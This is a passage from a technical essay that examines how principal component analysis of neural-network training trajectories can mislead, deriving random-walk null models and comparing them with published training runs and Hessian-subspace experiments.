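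Early in training, the paths tended to cross the contours at right angles, as a path of steepest descent would. With small batches and weight decay, the path later ran almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution. When the researchers cut the learning rate, the path kinked and dropped towards the centre. The kink is the most convincing of these observations because the researchers chose when to cut the learning rate, so they knew the cause and its timing. They concluded that the descent path is "very low dimensional" and that movement towards a nearby attractor seems to dominate it, which they found compatible with wide, nearly convex minima.

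The contours don't give the loss at the checkpoints themselves, which lie off the plane. The variance share gives a rough idea of how far off they are. If the plane holds a share s of the squared distances from the centre of the plot, the root-mean-square distance from the plane is

√((1 − s)/s)

times the root-mean-square distance within it. For s = 90% this ratio is one third. For s = 40% it is 1.22, so a typical checkpoint lies further from the plane than its dot lies from the centre.

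The resulting error in the loss also depends on curvature, which variance does not measure. In a quadratic bowl centred on the final network, the plane might hold 99% of the squared distances from that network. If the missing 1% lies along a direction with 1,000 times the curvature of those in the plane, it contributes about ten times as much loss as the other 99%.

Plotting software can hide a poor fit between the plane and the training path. The procedure that Chatzimichailidis and colleagues published with GradVis sets the height of each path point to the loss at its projection, not at the checkpoint, so the path always lies exactly on the surface, however badly the plane fits. Printing the true loss next to the contour value takes only one loss measurement per checkpoint, and a large gap between the two would warn the reader.

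The same procedure applies filter normalization to the principal components before plotting, which can tilt the plane. Suppose both weights of the two-weight network move by equal amounts and end at (10, 0.1). PC1 is then (1, 1)/√2 and captures all the variance, but normalization changes this axis to (10, 0.1), which captures only about 51%. The original variance shares therefore don't apply to the plotted plane.

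*Numerical Exploration of Training Loss Level-Sets in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) appears to contain a real case of the off-plane error. The paper follows paths along level sets, which are sets of parameters with the same training loss. Yet on the plane of the top two components, with the loss measured on a 100 by 100 grid, these paths appear to head into a region of substantially higher loss.

### From a variance share to a number of dimensions

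A high share of variance is open to interpretation, even when a plot reports it correctly. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) studied the 2,500 weights between two hidden layers of a network late in training. The first 35 principal components held more than 90% of the variance in these weights, and the paper takes this to suggest that the dynamics are "embedded in a low dimensional space".

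This is a fair description of where the path went. Saying that training happens in those 35 dimensions is a further claim, because it means that movement along them is what reduces the loss. Variance measures distance travelled, and a network can travel a long way through flat regions without improving, as Lipton's networks did after they had reached zero error. A short movement in another direction may be what reduces the loss.

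Estimates of dimension can also depend on the settings of the method. *Deep learning, stochastic gradient descent and diffusion maps* (2022) used diffusion maps, which infer the dimension of a set of points from the distances between neighbours. The initial analysis used a distance scale fixed at the start, which became too large as the steps shrank. This made training seem to settle into fewer and fewer dimensions. With the scale corrected, the estimated dimension fell within a few steps and then stayed the same.

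A more direct approach is to confine training to a few dimensions and see whether it still works. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) did this with fixed subspaces, chosen by how strongly changing the initial parameters along each direction affects the final parameters. Training in about 750 of the most sensitive directions, or about 1,000 of the least sensitive, did not significantly harm the final test loss. Training in the directions between those extremes made no progress. A network can therefore learn in the right small subspace, but this doesn't show that unrestricted training stays in such a subspace, or that PCA would find it.

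### Gradients in the top Hessian subspace

A better-known claim about small subspaces concerns gradients. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, looked at image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method that estimates each gradient from a random batch. At each point they took the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes, and measured the fraction of the gradient g that lies in their span:

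f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

The fraction started small and soon rose close to 1, including for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After roughly the first 100 steps, the top subspace changed little, while the span of the next k eigenvectors kept changing quickly.

Gur-Ari and colleagues then argue that a small gradient step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a step along g_top alone should lower it almost as much. They state the conclusion as a fact in the title, but in the abstract they write only that gradient descent "may happen mostly in this subspace".

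This is a claim about the direction of the gradient at one moment, while PCA describes movement accumulated over the whole run. The two can be completely different. Suppose every step moves 0.1 in a fixed direction y and 1 along a perpendicular direction x, with the sign of the x movement chosen at random. About 99% of each step's squared length is along x. After 10,000 steps, though, the random movements have mostly cancelled, and the displacement is about 100 along x and 1,000 along y. About 99% of the squared displacement is then along y. PCA of this path would therefore pick out y, although an analysis of single steps would pick out x.

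### What happened when training was restricted

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the gradient claim by removing parts of the update. They call the top Hessian subspace the dominant subspace and everything perpendicular to it the bulk. If P is the projection onto the dominant subspace and g is the gradient from a random batch, their two modified methods are

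- Dom-SGD: θ ← θ − ηPg
- Bulk-SGD: θ ← θ − η(g − Pg)

The experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from the SST-2 sentiment dataset. Each network first trained with ordinary SGD until a running average of ‖P∇L‖/‖∇L‖ passed 0.95, where P projects the gradient onto the dominant subspace. At that ratio, the projected part makes up about 90% of the gradient's squared length. The experiments then switched training methods and recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

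With Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as well as ordinary SGD did, although it discards most of each update. Both networks still had more to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was only about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a narrow valley, using the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

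The walls are steep along x and the floor slopes gently along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5), very close to the floor, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost entirely across the valley. Dom-SGD discards the small y component and steps only along x. Each step brings the network back to the floor, and the noise of the next batch pushes it off again. Since y stays at 0.5, the loss can't fall below 0.125 however many steps Dom-SGD takes.

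If noise causes the alignment, the alignment should disappear when the noise is removed. Switching from SGD to gradients computed on all the training data, still with a small learning rate, quickly reduced the share of the gradient in the dominant subspace to near zero, and switching back restored it. Yet the two methods followed closely matching paths from the same starting point, which is strong evidence that the gradient's direction at a single step is a poor predictor of where training is going.

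Training on all the data at once removes the sampling noise, but at large learning rates it still overshoots and bounces between the valley walls, so the gradient again lies mostly in the dominant subspace. Restricting updates to that subspace still stopped progress. Momentum and Adam also failed when restricted to it, although their unrestricted updates were less aligned with it to begin with.

Later papers obtained similar results. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the test with several workers that train separate copies of the model and average them at intervals, and dominant-only updates made the loss stall or diverge. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) replicated the original result but found that Bulk-SGD often diverged at larger learning rates when used from the start of training, so the dominant part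 of the update does have some use. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts separately and found that the dominant part mainly affects stability and the bulk part mainly affects speed. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) found that whether either kind of step lowers the expected loss depends on its size, so dominant-only training does not necessarily fail at every learning rate.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that learning takes place in the top Hessian subspace. They don't refute the PCA claim, because the bulk contains all but k of the network's dimensions, and the useful movement within it could still lie close to a plane. In the valley, the useful movement lies on a line along y, perpendicular to the dominant direction x, and PC1 of SGD's path points along y once SGD has reached the floor.

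Chatzimichailidis and colleagues rejected PCA paths as uninformative and recommended plotting along the top two Hessian eigenvectors, which they say show the optimizer's "true" path. In a valley like this one, those axes would mostly show the optimizer's corrections across the valley and leave out its progress along it.

### The missing baseline

How remarkable it is for two components to hold 80% or 90% of the variance depends on how much they would hold without any learning. For 200 independent random points in a space of very many dimensions, each of the 199 possible components would hold about 0.5% of the variance, and the first two together about 1%. Lipton's 81.39% looks remarkable by that standard.

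Each checkpoint starts where the previous one ended, so a random walk is a fairer null model than a set of independent points. A random walk also moves in small steps, but no training objective guides them. For a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculated that the first two principal components hold about 80% of the variance, and the first twelve about 95%.

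## What principal components show for a random walk

Each step of a random walk is an independent random draw with mean zero, but a PCA plot of the walk is a smooth arch, in which PC1 rises from the first checkpoint to the last while PC2 rises until the halfway point and then falls. Together they account for 76% of the variance, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein round to about 80%. All of this can be derived by hand from one fact about high-dimensional space and some trigonometry.

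### Perpendicular steps

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the checkpoints of the walk and rₜ = xₜ₊₁ − xₜ the step after checkpoint t. We measure length in units that make the average squared length of a step 1. If the noise is spread evenly over d dimensions, each entry of a step has variance 1/d. The inner product of two steps is then a sum of d tiny terms with random signs, so its average is 0 and its typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. With many more dimensions than steps, we can therefore treat the steps as perpendicular vectors of length 1.

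By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between two checkpoints is then just the number of steps between them:

‖xₛ − xₜ‖² = |s − t|.

In a high-dimensional random walk with steps of unit length, checkpoints 100 steps apart are about ten units apart. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, show that for normally distributed steps, the squared distance between the checkpoints at steps s and t is exactly |s − t| times a random factor whose spread shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

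A PCA curve depends only on the distances between checkpoints. All high-dimensional random walks with n checkpoints therefore have the same curve, up to scale and mirror images, whatever distribution the steps come from.

### From distances to cosines

To find the curve, we need the eigenvectors of G = YYᵀ, the matrix of inner products between the centred checkpoints. Let D be the matrix with n − 1 rows that subtracts each checkpoint from the next one. Row t has −1 in position t, 1 in position t + 1 and zeros elsewhere. The rows of DY are the steps, because the subtraction cancels the mean. The steps are perpendicular unit vectors, so

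DGDᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. Now define A = DᵀD. For four checkpoints its rows are (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). For any n, A has 2 on the diagonal except for a 1 at each end, and −1 beside the diagonal. Mathematicians call it the Laplacian of a path graph, meaning a row of points in which each is joined to its neighbours.

G is the pseudo-inverse of A. It has the same eigenvectors, every positive eigenvalue μ becomes 1/μ, and the eigenvalue 0 stays 0. To see this, multiply DGDᵀ = I by Dᵀ on the left and by D on the right, which gives AGA = A. Suppose that Au = μu with μ positive. Applying both sides of AGA = A to u and dividing by μ gives

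A(Gu) = u = A(u/μ).

A sends a vector to zero only if all its entries are equal, so Gu and u/μ can differ only by such a vector. The entries of Gu sum to zero because the data are centred, and the entries of u sum to zero because u is perpendicular to the vector of ones. The difference is therefore zero, and Gu = u/μ.

That leaves the eigenvectors of A. Try a cosine wave, u(t) = cos(kaₜ), where the angle aₜ = π(t − ½)/n runs from just above 0 to just below π over the course of the walk. For any checkpoint between the ends, the matching entry of Au is

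2cos(kaₜ) − cos(kaₜ − πk/n) − cos(kaₜ + πk/n) = (2 − 2cos(πk/n)) · cos(kaₜ).

This is a fixed multiple of u(t), as required. The first row of A gives only u(1) − u(2), but the formula still holds there. The wave extended back to t = 0 has the same value as at t = 1, so 2u(1) − u(0) − u(2) also equals u(1) − u(2). The last row works the same way. The values k = 1 to n − 1 give every eigenvector except the constant one.

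The k-th principal component of a random walk therefore has

- eigenvalue λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)),
- PC scores ±√(2λₖ/n) · cos(πk(t − ½)/n).

PC1 is half a period of a cosine, PC2 is a full period, PC3 is one and a half, and so on.

### A walk along the edges of a cube

Three steps connect four checkpoints, and in three dimensions all three steps can be exactly perpendicular to each other, as they are on a path along three edges of a cube from one corner to the opposite corner.

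| Checkpoint | Position | PC1 score | PC2 score | PC3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.854 | −0.354 | −0.146 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.354 | 0.354 | −0.354 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.854 | −0.354 | 0.146 |

The formula gives eigenvalues of 1/(2 − √2) = 1.707, 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/(2 + √2) = 0.293. Each equals the sum of the squared scores in its column. The eigenvalues add up to 2.5, so the components explain 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance.

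The three steps have the same length and no direction in common, so the second differs from the others only in its order. Yet PC2 rises before the second step and falls after it, and a reader who expected stages could interpret the plot as showing an early phase, a plateau and a late phase.

### How the variance divides

The total variance, the sum of squared distances from the mean, equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of checkpoints, divided by n. For a random walk this is (n² − 1)/6, or 2.5 for the cube. Component k's share of the variance is therefore 6λₖ/(n² − 1).

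In a long walk πk/n is small for the first few components, and 2 − 2cos x is close to x² when x is small. So λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²), and the share approaches

6/(π²k²).

These limits add up to 1, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The shares reach them quickly:

| Checkpoints | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC1 and PC2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 25.0% | none | 100% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 88.3% |
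| 10 | 61.9% | 15.9% | 7.4% | 77.8% |
| 21 | 61.0% | 15.3% | 6.9% | 76.4% |
| Limit | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 76.0% |

(The earlier example with checkpoints at (1, 0, 2), (4, 3, 2) and (5, 2, 6) is a case of the first row. Its two steps are perpendicular and equally long, which is why its shares were 75% and 25%.)

Lipton's 81.39% for two components is only slightly above the 76% that a long random walk would give.

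The shares fall off so steeply because a position is a running sum of steps. Slow fluctuations in the steps add up to large ones in the position, while fast fluctuations cancel before they grow large. *Structural coarse-graining enables noise-robust functional connectivity and reveals hidden inter-subject variability* (2026) makes this point about recordings of brain activity. It attributes the 1/k² pattern to summing over time, which all random walks share, and shows that the pattern arises without any interaction between the signals.

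### The published derivation

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same formula another way. They replace the matrix that relates positions to steps with a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves, so this derivation doesn't require guessing them.

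The replacement joins the last checkpoint to the first and turns the path into a ring. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022), a blog post that works through the paper, gives the ring's eigenvalues as 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), nearly all of which come in equal pairs. The smallest positive one is about four times the path's, however long the walk is, even though the paper relies on theorems that the two kinds of matrix become equivalent as they grow. The smallest eigenvalues of A become the largest shares of variance, so the ring, taken literally, would give PC1 and PC2 about 30% each, and the plot of one against the other would be a circle.

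The paper's formula has πk/n, which is correct for the path, so the conclusion holds even though this step of the argument is loose. The paper also divides by the total variance of the uncentred walk, n(n + 1)/2, but then rescales the shares to add up to 1, which removes the error. Moore and Ahmed had already given the correct total, (n² − 1)/6. The blog post also derives this total, but its final formula has n + 1 instead of n, which would give PC1 105% of the variance for the cube.

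For a random walk, the squared distance between two checkpoints depends only on the time between them. A quicker explanation, from hardmath123, says the same of their inner product, which would make the eigenvectors waves. This is not quite right. In the cube example, the inner products of the centred checkpoints with themselves are 0.875, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.875, even though the time separation is zero in each case.

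### Arches and loops

The scores of a long walk are simple enough to plot by hand. Let a run from 0 to π over the walk, and let A₁ = √(2n)/π. With the signs chosen so that every component starts out rising,

- PC1 = −A₁ cos a
- PC2 = −(A₁/2) cos 2a
- PC3 = −(A₁/3) cos 3a.

Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, substituting the first line into the second gives

PC2 = A₁/2 − PC1²/A₁,

which is a parabola. PC2 peaks when a = π/2, exactly halfway through the walk. PC3 turns at one third and at two thirds. In general, component k has k − 1 turning points, and they divide the walk into k equal parts.

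Plots of one such cosine against another are Lissajous curves. PC3 against PC1 is an S-shaped cubic. PC3 against PC2 makes a loop, because the scores on both components are the same at one sixth of the walk as at five sixths. The curve appears to cross itself there because the plot leaves out PC1, not because the walk returns to an earlier position. In a walk of 1,000 steps, those two checkpoints are about 26 units apart, while the two ends are about 32 units apart.

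Lorch found the same patterns in training runs, but a random walk produces them even without momentum. The first half of a random walk is also a random walk, so applying PCA to only the first 500 of 1,000 steps moves the turn in PC2 from step 500 to step 250, whereas a turn caused by an event at step 500 would not move.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the theory against a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the gap between the predicted and simulated scores was generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. The variance shares also matched 6/(π²k²), except among the very last components, where the simulated shares were slightly higher. They attributed this to the finite size of the simulation. Higher shares there also follow from the exact eigenvalues, since λₖ levels off near 1/4 for the last components, whereas n²/(π²k²) falls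 to about 1/10.

### Why an aimless path seems to have a direction

It is natural to object that PC1 rises at every step, and that a path which always advances along some line must have been heading somewhere. The formula for the component itself answers this. Written in terms of the steps, the k-th principal component is

vₖ = √(2/n) · Σₜ sin(πkt/n) rₜ.

PC1 is thus a weighted sum of all the steps, with every weight positive. Each step advances the walk along PC1 by √(2/n) · sin(πt/n). For 1,000 checkpoints, this is at most 0.045 of the step's length, so every step is nearly perpendicular to PC1. PCA can still find this direction because it chooses it after all the steps are known, and a space with so many dimensions always contains a direction along which every step has a small positive component.

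The weights in PC2 are positive for the first half of the steps and negative for the second half, so the walk's projection onto PC2 reverses direction halfway through. In the cube example, PC1 is (0.5, 0.707, 0.5) and PC2 is (0.707, 0, −0.707).

If the walk continues, the new steps are nearly perpendicular to the old PC1, and the steady rise along it stops. Moore and Ahmed based a test on this, computing the components from the first half of a 100-dimensional walk and projecting the second half onto them. PC1 lost most of its dominance. When they also cut the second half into stretches of 25 steps and averaged the results, the variance was roughly equal along all the components. In a second simulation, movement in 14 of the 100 dimensions was ten times as large as in the rest. Ordinary PCA again put most of the variance on PC1, but the test on later data clearly showed that 14 dimensions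 stood out.

Lorch's idea of pushing the parameters along PC1 to speed up training would not work for a random walk, because PC1 summarises the steps already taken and the next step does not depend on them.

### Conditions for the result

The derivation assumes that the noise is spread over many directions, with no small group of them dominating. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein state the condition as a covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances of a step's entries) whose rank is much larger than the number of steps, but high rank alone is not enough. Suppose that half of the noise variance lies along one direction and the rest is spread thinly over 9,999 others. The matrix has full rank, but two steps have a typical inner product of about 0.5, so they are far from perpendicular. In the paper's test, with a random covariance matrix, 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 steps, the curves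 were noisier but still recognisable as Lissajous curves.

The stated condition is also stricter than necessary. Every component follows the formula when there are many more dimensions than steps, but the first few follow it even without that condition. Moore and Ahmed simulated walks in far fewer dimensions and found that PC1's average share of the variance stayed close to the limiting 61%, whatever the number of dimensions or steps. Individual walks scattered more widely around that average when there were fewer dimensions. The effect is therefore not limited to enormous networks, though neural networks show it with very little scatter.

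The steps also have to be independent, but with momentum each update carries over a fraction γ of the one before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the scores are still cosines in this case, and that in the limit of a long walk the shares are the same as without momentum. A step's influence fades over roughly 1/(1 − γ) further steps, so a walk much longer than that looks like an ordinary random walk with bigger steps. In a walk of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.999, that influence lasts as long as the walk, and the first few components deviated from the prediction.

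Finally, the expected squared distance between consecutive checkpoints must be constant. If the steps shrink during the walk, or the checkpoints are closer together at the start, the turning points no longer divide the training steps into equal parts.

### The same arch in other fields

Moore and Ahmed were studying influenza, not neural networks. Immunologists describe strains of the virus as points in an "antigenic space", where distance measures how poorly antibodies against one strain work against another. Earlier studies had found that a two-dimensional map reproduced the laboratory data on the H3N2 strain well, and that using more than five dimensions brought no improvement. This looks like good evidence that the virus evolves in a space of few dimensions, particularly since researchers had tested the two-dimensional map on measurements not used to build it.

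Moore and Ahmed simulated a random walk in 100 dimensions, hid a tenth of the distances and drew maps from the rest. Maps with more than two dimensions predicted the hidden distances no better than two-dimensional maps. The hidden distances come from the same walk and fit the same arch, so predicting them well does not guard against reading too much into the map, although success on held-out data usually does. The actual H3N2 data resembled a high-dimensional walk. The squared distance between yearly averages grew in proportion to the number of years between them, and the data were unlikely to have come from a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions.

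Economists call this the problem of spurious factors. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulates 100 unrelated series over 100 periods, half of them random walks and half pure noise. Three principal components seem to account for 38% of the variance, although the series share no common factor. In genetics, hardmath123 credits a 2008 paper by Novembre and Stephens with explaining the waves that had appeared in PCA maps of human populations. In neuroscience, Dyer and Kording (2023) echo a similar warning by Shinn in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, cautioning that the pattern that seems most intuitive after dimensionality reduction can mislead.

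The arch can also appear when no network is being trained. Some interpretability methods use a sampler, a program that takes small noisy steps around a trained network to explore the loss nearby. Until the sampler has travelled far enough for the loss to pull it back, a PCA plot of its positions will show a smooth arch even if the sampler favours no direction. The arch is therefore not evidence that the sampler has a hidden bias.

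### Adding a constant drift

Training is supposed to make progress, so a fairer comparison adds a constant drift of length δ in a fixed direction to every step of the random walk. If δ = 0.1, the drift makes up only about 1% of the squared length of a typical step, too little to notice in a single update.

Over many steps it adds up. After t steps the drift has carried the walk a distance δt, while the noise has carried it about √t. Summed over n evenly spaced checkpoints and measured from the mean, the two contributions to the variance are

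- drift: δ² n(n² − 1)/12
- noise: (n² − 1)/6.

The ratio of drift to noise is δ²n/2, so the drift exceeds the noise after n = 2/δ² steps, or 200 steps for δ = 0.1. The large-n formulas give the following results before and after that point.

| Steps, with δ = 0.1 | Drift variance divided by noise variance | PC1 share | Part of PC1's squared length along the drift | PC2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
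| 20 | 0.1 | 64% | 14% | 14% |
| 200 | 1 | 80% | 62% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 96% | 94% | 1% |

After 20 steps, PC1 is mostly a sum of the noise in the steps already taken, but after 2,000 it points almost exactly along the drift and would predict where the walk goes next. The plot of PC1 against time barely changes, because the half-period of a cosine produced by noise and the straight line produced by drift have a correlation above 0.99.

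A more direct way to detect drift is to plot the squared distance between checkpoints against the number of steps s between them. For a pure random walk, the plot is a straight line. With drift, the squared distance is s + δ²s², so the plot curves upwards. For δ = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 100 steps. This method doesn't use principal components, so it avoids the problem of choosing a direction after seeing the trajectory.

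Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say in a footnote that in a long walk with drift, PC1 captures the drift and the remaining components behave as they would without it. PC2 remains a full-period cosine because the drift is linear in time and that cosine is symmetric about the midpoint, so the two are uncorrelated. PC3 changes only slightly. The noise does not restart its series of cosines at PC2, with half a period and 61% of the remaining variance, because PC2 has to change direction if PC1 rises throughout.

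The plot of PC2 against PC1 therefore keeps its arch, with the two feet bent slightly outwards, and PC2 still turns at half time. A constant drift has no stages, yet it produces this turn and can also account for a PC1 share well above 61% and steady progress in one direction.

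## How closely real training resembles a random walk

A random walk with constant drift still leaves out much of what an optimizer does. Momentum makes consecutive steps alike, the loss pulls the parameters towards a minimum, and the steps usually shrink as training goes on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added each of these to the random walk in turn and compared the plots with those of real training runs.

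### Momentum and the pull of a minimum

Write φₖ = πk/n. The eigenvalue formula that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive for a random walk with momentum γ can be factored as

λₖ = 1/(2 − 2cos φₖ) × 1/(1 + γ² − 2γ cos φₖ).

The left factor is the same as for a plain random walk. The right factor is nearly constant while φₖ is far below 1 − γ, so it hardly changes the relative sizes of the first few components, but it shrinks the later ones. Momentum therefore shifts variance towards the early components in a walk of finite length. For a momentum of 0.9842, the value used for ResNet-50, and a path of 1,500 steps, the formula gives about 68% of the variance for PC1 and 16% for PC2. Noise and momentum alone put about 84% of the variance in these two components, compared with 76% for the plain walk.

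The pull of a minimum changes more. In an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, every step adds noise and also moves the point back towards the minimum by a fixed fraction a of its distance:

x(t+1) = (1 − a) x(t) + noise.

Gradient descent with learning rate η does this in a bowl of curvature κ, with a = ηκ. As before, the noise in one step has an average squared length of 1. In many dimensions it is also almost perpendicular to the current position, so by Pythagoras's theorem each step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by (1 − a)² and then adds 1. These two effects balance at a distance of

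1/√(a(2 − a)).

For a = 0.01, this distance is about 7.1. Its square is 50.25, which the pull reduces to 49.25 and the noise raises back to 50.25. If the process starts at the minimum, the pull has a clear effect only after about 1/(a(2 − a)) steps, here 50.

| Steps from the minimum, with a = 0.01 | Typical distance from it | Distance for a free random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
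| 200 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 31.6 |

After that, the path wanders over a sphere around the minimum. Each coordinate keeps crossing zero, but in many dimensions the coordinates almost never all come near zero at once, so the process does not return to the minimum. The average position along the path is a good estimate of the minimum only if the path is long. With a = 0.01, the average of 50 consecutive positions is about 6.5 units from the minimum, and the average of 1,000 positions is 3 units away.

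While the process still behaves like a free walk, PCA gives the usual cosines. Later the eigenvalues are approximately

λₖ = 1/(a² + (1 − a)φₖ²).

(The published version has 2πk/n instead of πk/n, which is inconsistent with the paper's other formulas.) When φₖ is well below a, the a² term dominates and the components have almost equal variance. Over 1,000 steps with a = 0.01, this makes the variances of the first few components almost equal and reduces PC1's share from 61% to about 20%. In simulations of that length, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the curves were almost identical to a free walk's at a = 0.0001, visibly different at a = 0.001 and unrecognisable at a = 0.1.

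Drift also makes squared distance curve upwards when plotted against the number of steps between checkpoints, whereas a pull towards a minimum makes it level off, at about 100 for a = 0.01.

Networks start training away from a minimum, though. If the process starts 100 units away with a = 0.01, the pull in the first step is one unit long, the same as the noise. The path looks like a random walk whose drift gradually fades. It heads inwards for about 260 steps before it reaches the sphere, and PC1 accounts for over 90% of its variance up to that point.

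### Flat directions take over the plot

Real loss surfaces curve much more in some directions than in others. Within each group of directions with similar curvature, the training trajectory behaves like a separate Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, and it stops spreading out in the high-curvature directions long before it does in the flat ones.

Suppose that a network has 25 million parameters, that the pull is 0.1 in 99% of the directions and zero in the other 1%, and that the noise is the same in all of them. The squared distance travelled in the steep directions levels off at 5.2 within a few dozen steps. In the flat directions it grows by only 0.01 per step, but reaches 100 after 10,000 steps. PCA exaggerates this difference, because the movement in the steep directions is spread over thousands of components, while the movement in the flat ones is concentrated in a few. PC1 of the flat part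 has about a thousand times the variance of any component of the steep part. The plot therefore shows a clean arch that comes almost entirely from the 1% of directions that don't affect the loss.

Training can also make slow progress along nearly flat directions, as it did along the floor of the narrow valley. This progress is indistinguishable from random wandering in a plot of the parameters.

The same calculation applies to the samplers that researchers use to estimate the local learning coefficient. Carroll and colleagues run theirs for 4,000 steps from a checkpoint. With their settings, the pull of the loss takes about 667/κ steps to matter in a direction of curvature κ, so the sampler moves freely for the whole run in directions with curvature below about 0.17. They also add a weak pull back to the checkpoint, but this alone would take around four million steps to have an effect. Such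 free movement produces an arch. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how similar curves from a sampler misled two researchers into concluding that it was unstable in some hidden direction, although all their large-scale measurements looked stable.

### Shrinking steps

Training usually moves the parameters further at the beginning than at the end. In a random walk with shrinking steps, checkpoints likewise get closer together over time. The walk's curve has a long tail when plotted in principal components.

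Shrinking steps also move the turning points. Suppose the variance of the noise halves every 100 steps in a walk of 1,000 steps. The walk then covers half of its total squared distance in the first 100 steps, and PC2 turns at about step 200 instead of step 500, even though nothing special happens then. A turn well before the halfway point is therefore no better evidence of an event than a turn in the middle, unless the analysis accounts for step sizes.

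Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested this null model by training a linear model to reproduce a hidden list of 10,000 weights from random inputs. The linear model's gradient is proportional to its prediction error, so its steps shrank as it learned, and the decline was exponential. The researchers then ran a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, which had no error to reduce, with noise that shrank at the rate fitted to the linear model's steps. Its PCA curves looked very similar to those of the linear model.

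### Two training runs

The main comparison uses two image classifiers of very different sizes. The smaller is a linear model without bias terms, which reached a validation accuracy of 29.1% after 10,000 training steps on CIFAR-10. The larger is ResNet-50-v2, which reached 71.46% after 150,000 steps on ImageNet with momentum and a falling learning rate. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein left out batch normalization because it could have confounded their analysis of the trajectory.

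Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saved each model's parameters at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, and at wider intervals over the whole run. (A figure caption gives 1,000 steps for the linear model, and their poster gives 15,000 for the middle of the ResNet run.) Before applying PCA, they used a random projection to reduce ResNet-50's roughly 25 million parameters to 30,000 numbers. This shouldn't matter much, since such a projection typically changes a squared distance by less than 1%, and the PCA curve depends only on distances.

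| Part of training | Linear model | ResNet-50-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Curves most like a random walk, but with more variance in the early components | Close to a random walk, except for a larger PC1 |
| Middle | Variances nearly flat after PC1; higher components look like noise | Curves strongly resemble a random walk, with a larger PC1 and the ends of the arch turned outwards |
| End | Higher components dominated by noise | Weaker resemblance; PC1 dominates most |

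Over the whole run, the curves of both models resembled a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps.

The linear model behaved as theory predicts for an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. It had largely converged by the middle of training, and its higher components then changed from smooth waves to clouds of points. Its variances after PC1 were nearly equal, as expected once the process has had time to settle. Even if the underlying variances were exactly equal, the measured ones would differ by chance, and PCA would sort them from largest to smallest.

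ResNet-50 stayed closer to a random walk than the linear model did, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein call "perhaps remarkable". A likely explanation is that a network with 25 million parameters has many nearly flat directions, along which it can keep moving freely for far more than 1,500 steps. The comparison doesn't measure curvature, so it doesn't test this explanation.

PC1's oversized share of the variance is the clearest departure from a random walk. Momentum doesn't explain it, because the formula above gives a share of only about 68% with momentum in a window of this length. A drift would explain both the large share and the outward turn at the ends of the arch. The drift could be small, since over 1,500 steps a constant part of the gradient only 3.7% as long as the noise would account for half of the total variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein conclude that ResNet-50 moves in a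 consistent direction over long stretches of training, like an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process that starts far from its minimum.

PC1's share of the variance is thus better evidence of directed movement than the curve's shape. The components after PC1, which produce the curve's turning points, were the ones that matched the random walk.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the curves by eye and report one run of each model. Both models are image classifiers, whereas developmental interpretability mostly studies transformers, which researchers often train with Adam. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, which changes how the noise is spread over the parameters. These experiments don't establish that the picture is similar for transformers, though it would be reasonable to expect so.

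### A matching plot doesn't make training a random walk

ResNet-50 learned to sort most of its validation images into the right one of 1,000 classes, which a random walk through 25 million dimensions would not do. If training and a random walk both produce an arch, then the arch is little evidence of whether the network was learning.

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process shows that the curve depends little on the loss. When the process starts at the minimum, its loss can't fall below its starting value, but its first steps trace the same arch as a random walk on a flat surface.

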